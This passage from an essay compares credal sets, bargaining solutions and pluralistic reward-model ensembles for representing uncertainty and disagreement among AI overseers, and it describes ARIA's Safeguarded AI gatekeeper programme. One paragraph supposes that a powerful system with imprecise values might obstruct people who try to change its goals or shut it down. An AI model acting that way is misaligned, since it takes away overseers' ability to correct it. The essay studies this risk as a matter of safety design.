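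Defenders of sets can admit that the boundary is vague and that formalizing it involves some rounding, but the rounding may not affect the choice. Lowering the autonomy overseer's minimum from 0.4 to 0.38 reduces the lower expectation of Act 1 from 4.8 to 4.6, but does not change the recommendations of maximin, maximality or E-admissibility. A similar change to a single distribution can reverse the choice, since Act 1 is better at (0.45, 0.33, 0.22) and Act 2 is better at (0.43, 0.35, 0.22).

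Decisions made with sets can also be sensitive to small changes in a report, as when a single overseer's minimum for autonomy determined the choice of Act 1. The choice changes between a minimum of 0.45 and one of 0.46, so an overseer who can't tell those two numbers apart could determine the decision by how they round. But before relying on the result, the system can check whether a small change to a report would alter the decision, and ask that overseer again if it would.

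When an overseer is pressed for a best guess, she may give the number she finds least uncomfortable rather than one she believes, and different ways of asking could produce different numbers. This is a reason to doubt the related objection that the system should use people's best guesses because they can always name one if pressed. Lassiter argues, conversely, that people who can't state an exact probability might still have one, just as we use complicated grammar without being able to say how many relative clauses we just used. He is right that hesitating doesn't prove someone's beliefs are imprecise, but a system that has only the overseer's words can't use a probability she can't report.

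The best evidence for using exact probabilities comes from forecasting, where skilled people who give them for political events do much better than chance. They would presumably lose information if they gave only wide ranges. But judgements about values can't be checked against outcomes, so it is hard to say how precise an overseer's probabilities should be.

### Ignorance, vagueness and disagreement

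The comparison so far assumes that one value hypothesis is right and the system doesn't know which. A credal set over value hypotheses suits this kind of uncertainty well, because evidence can count for or against each hypothesis, and the set can show how little evidence there is.

Values can also be vague. Suppose a patient with a high fever asks to stop treatment. Even complete information about the patient's brain, the world and logic might not settle whether carrying out the request would respect the patient's autonomy, because the concept of autonomy has no sharp boundary in such cases. A system that learns the concept from people's examples will draw a boundary anyway. Where there are no examples, that boundary may reflect the training method more than anything people value.

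A designer could leave the system's account of human values imprecise. The argument for this is that a system that maximises one precise version of human values could do terrible harm if that version is slightly wrong. Hedging between versions is somewhat wasteful, but the waste may be tolerable, especially if extra resources matter less and less to people once they have plenty.

Critics worry that if nothing ever resolves the fuzziness, a powerful system would go on spending resources on values that people might have had but don't. It might also obstruct people who tried to clarify their values, since they would then want to change its goals or shut it down. The danger is smaller if people can always correct the system, but then that ability provides most of the protection.

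The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of uncertainty. A system can waste resources on values people "don't have" only if there is a fact about which values they do have, and in truly vague cases there isn't one. But the worry about obstruction still applies in those cases, because people can later decide where to draw a line that was vague before. Fuzzy values therefore seem safer as a temporary measure, in a system that people can replace.

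When human values are vague, a set of utility functions represents them better than a set of probability distributions. Each function is one acceptable way of making the values precise, and one act is better than another only if it is better on all of them. This is close to Levi's treatment of unresolved values. Apart from ties, the rule ranks acts the same way as the vacuous credal set over the same functions. Unlike the credal set, however, this approach gives no function a probability of being the right one, so a survey can't make a function more probable. People remove a function when they decide that it isn't an acceptable reading of what they meant. The functions also don't need a common scale, because doubling all the numbers in one of them doesn't change which act it favours.

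Overseers can also disagree without being uncertain. Suppose one is sure that only autonomy matters and another is sure that only welfare does. If the system asks for probabilities, each will give their own value a probability of 1, and the intersection of their sets of distributions will be empty. Neither has made a mistake, so a bargain between them makes more sense than a correction.

The Nash bargaining solution, a standard proposal in economics, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Let asking again, worth 5.2 to each, be the fallback, and let the system carry out Act 1 with probability q and Act 2 otherwise. The gains are:

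autonomy overseer: 10q + 2(1 − q) − 5.2 = 8q − 3.2

welfare overseer: 10(1 − q) − 5.2 = 4.8 − 10q

Both are positive if q is between 0.4 and 0.48, and their product is largest at q = 0.44. The autonomy overseer then gets 5.52 and the welfare overseer 5.6. The result doesn't depend on a common scale, since doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every q.

A third overseer who cares only about fairness would reject this deal. She gets 4 from Act 1 and 5 from Act 2, so she prefers asking again to any lottery between them. If everyone has a veto, the system asks again. So somebody has to decide who takes part and what happens if they disagree, and more evidence about values may not settle either question.

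Real overseers will probably be ignorant, vague and opposed to one another at the same time. The system could keep a separate credal set for each person's values and look for a bargain that each person would accept under every distribution in their set. That would use sets to represent what the system doesn't know about each person, without treating differences between people as errors.

### Fitting reward functions to disagreement

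Researchers have already tested, on language models, a method that represents disagreement with a single distribution. Ordinary reward models tend to follow the majority when annotators disagree about which of two answers is better. To address this, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with an ensemble, a small collection of reward functions with weights that add up to 1.

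Its central requirement is pairwise calibration. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that prefer one answer should match the fraction of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer the first answer, reward functions with a total weight of 0.6 should prefer it. The calibration error is the squared difference between this weight and the fraction of annotators, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers.

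Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with a finite list of answers and known vote shares, but an approximate one doesn't have to be large. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators. The reason is much the same as in opinion polling. If we drew k annotators at random and used their own preferences, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 annotators would be enough for an error of 0.01. Halpern and colleagues also show that removing reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population has a limited effect on calibration.

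Nobody can observe annotators' complete preferences, so the method builds the ensemble one model at a time. It trains the first reward model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, readjusting all the weights after each addition. Halpern and colleagues trained eight models this way on each of four datasets, starting from versions of Llama-3-8B, an open language model. The datasets ranged from about 3,200 to 263,000 pairs of answers. The average share of annotators who sided with the majority ranged from 63% to 84% across the datasets. The largest dataset used scores from other models in place of annotators.

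On prompts held back from training, ensembles of two to four models were already better calibrated than any single deterministic reward function could be. Calibration levelled off at around six models. The models in an ensemble also ranked possible answers differently, though they differed least on the smallest dataset, a collection of Reddit post summaries.

A deterministic reward function is a weak baseline because it always predicts that one answer is certain to be preferred. When annotators split 60 to 40, its squared error is at least 0.16, while a single model that predicts "60% will prefer this one" could have an error of zero. The ensemble adds a set of separate viewpoints, each of which developers can use to train its own version of the language model. A system could then show users several answers, let them choose a viewpoint, or draw one at random in proportion to its weight.

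Those weights are shares of opinion. An answer that 90% of annotators prefer is not necessarily 90% likely to be right, and Halpern and colleagues don't claim that it is. They say that for highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than reflecting the population's opinions.

Their data also don't fully determine how preferences are distributed. Suppose half the annotators prefer answer A to B, and half prefer C to D. The vote shares would be the same whether one camp likes A and C and the other B and D, or one likes A and D and the other B and C. In general, infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same votes, and the method only requires a calibrated one. Each vote share is a linear constraint on the distribution over preferences, so the distributions that fit form a closed, convex set, like the sets that overseers' reports produce. A system could keep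 that whole set and check which conclusions hold for every distribution in it. This would be a useful way to represent disagreement with imprecise probability, but the set would describe how opinions are distributed among people, not which values are right.

### Imprecise probability in Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British public research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), is the best-known AI safety programme to allow for imprecise probability. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. AI systems would help people build mathematical models of a setting such as an electricity grid, and a "gatekeeper" would let another AI system act there only after checking a quantitative guarantee of safety. A safety requirement might limit the probability that the system injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

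The plan called for one framework that covers both Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't. For some of the guarantees, a program would search for the worst case among the unknowns without probabilities. Dalrymple also pointed to minimax weighted expected regret as relevant work. These ideas were mainly for uncertainty about the world, such as how a grid behaves. For people's differing priorities, the plan proposed that groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks, with "quantitative bargaining solutions" to help them reach a decision. Using separate methods for the two problems fits the distinction between ignorance and disagreement quite well.

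The programme has since changed direction. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new version of the thesis from May 2026, gives two reasons. AI progressed faster than originally expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Early international agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

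Ammann still wants the tools to handle imprecise probabilistic models, and the research still includes bargaining between stakeholders, even when information about their preferences is incomplete. A credal set could represent this incomplete information about each stakeholder. But neither version of the thesis proposes intersecting what different stakeholders say, and nobody else appears to have published an explicit proposal for an AI system that intersects overseers' reports about human values.
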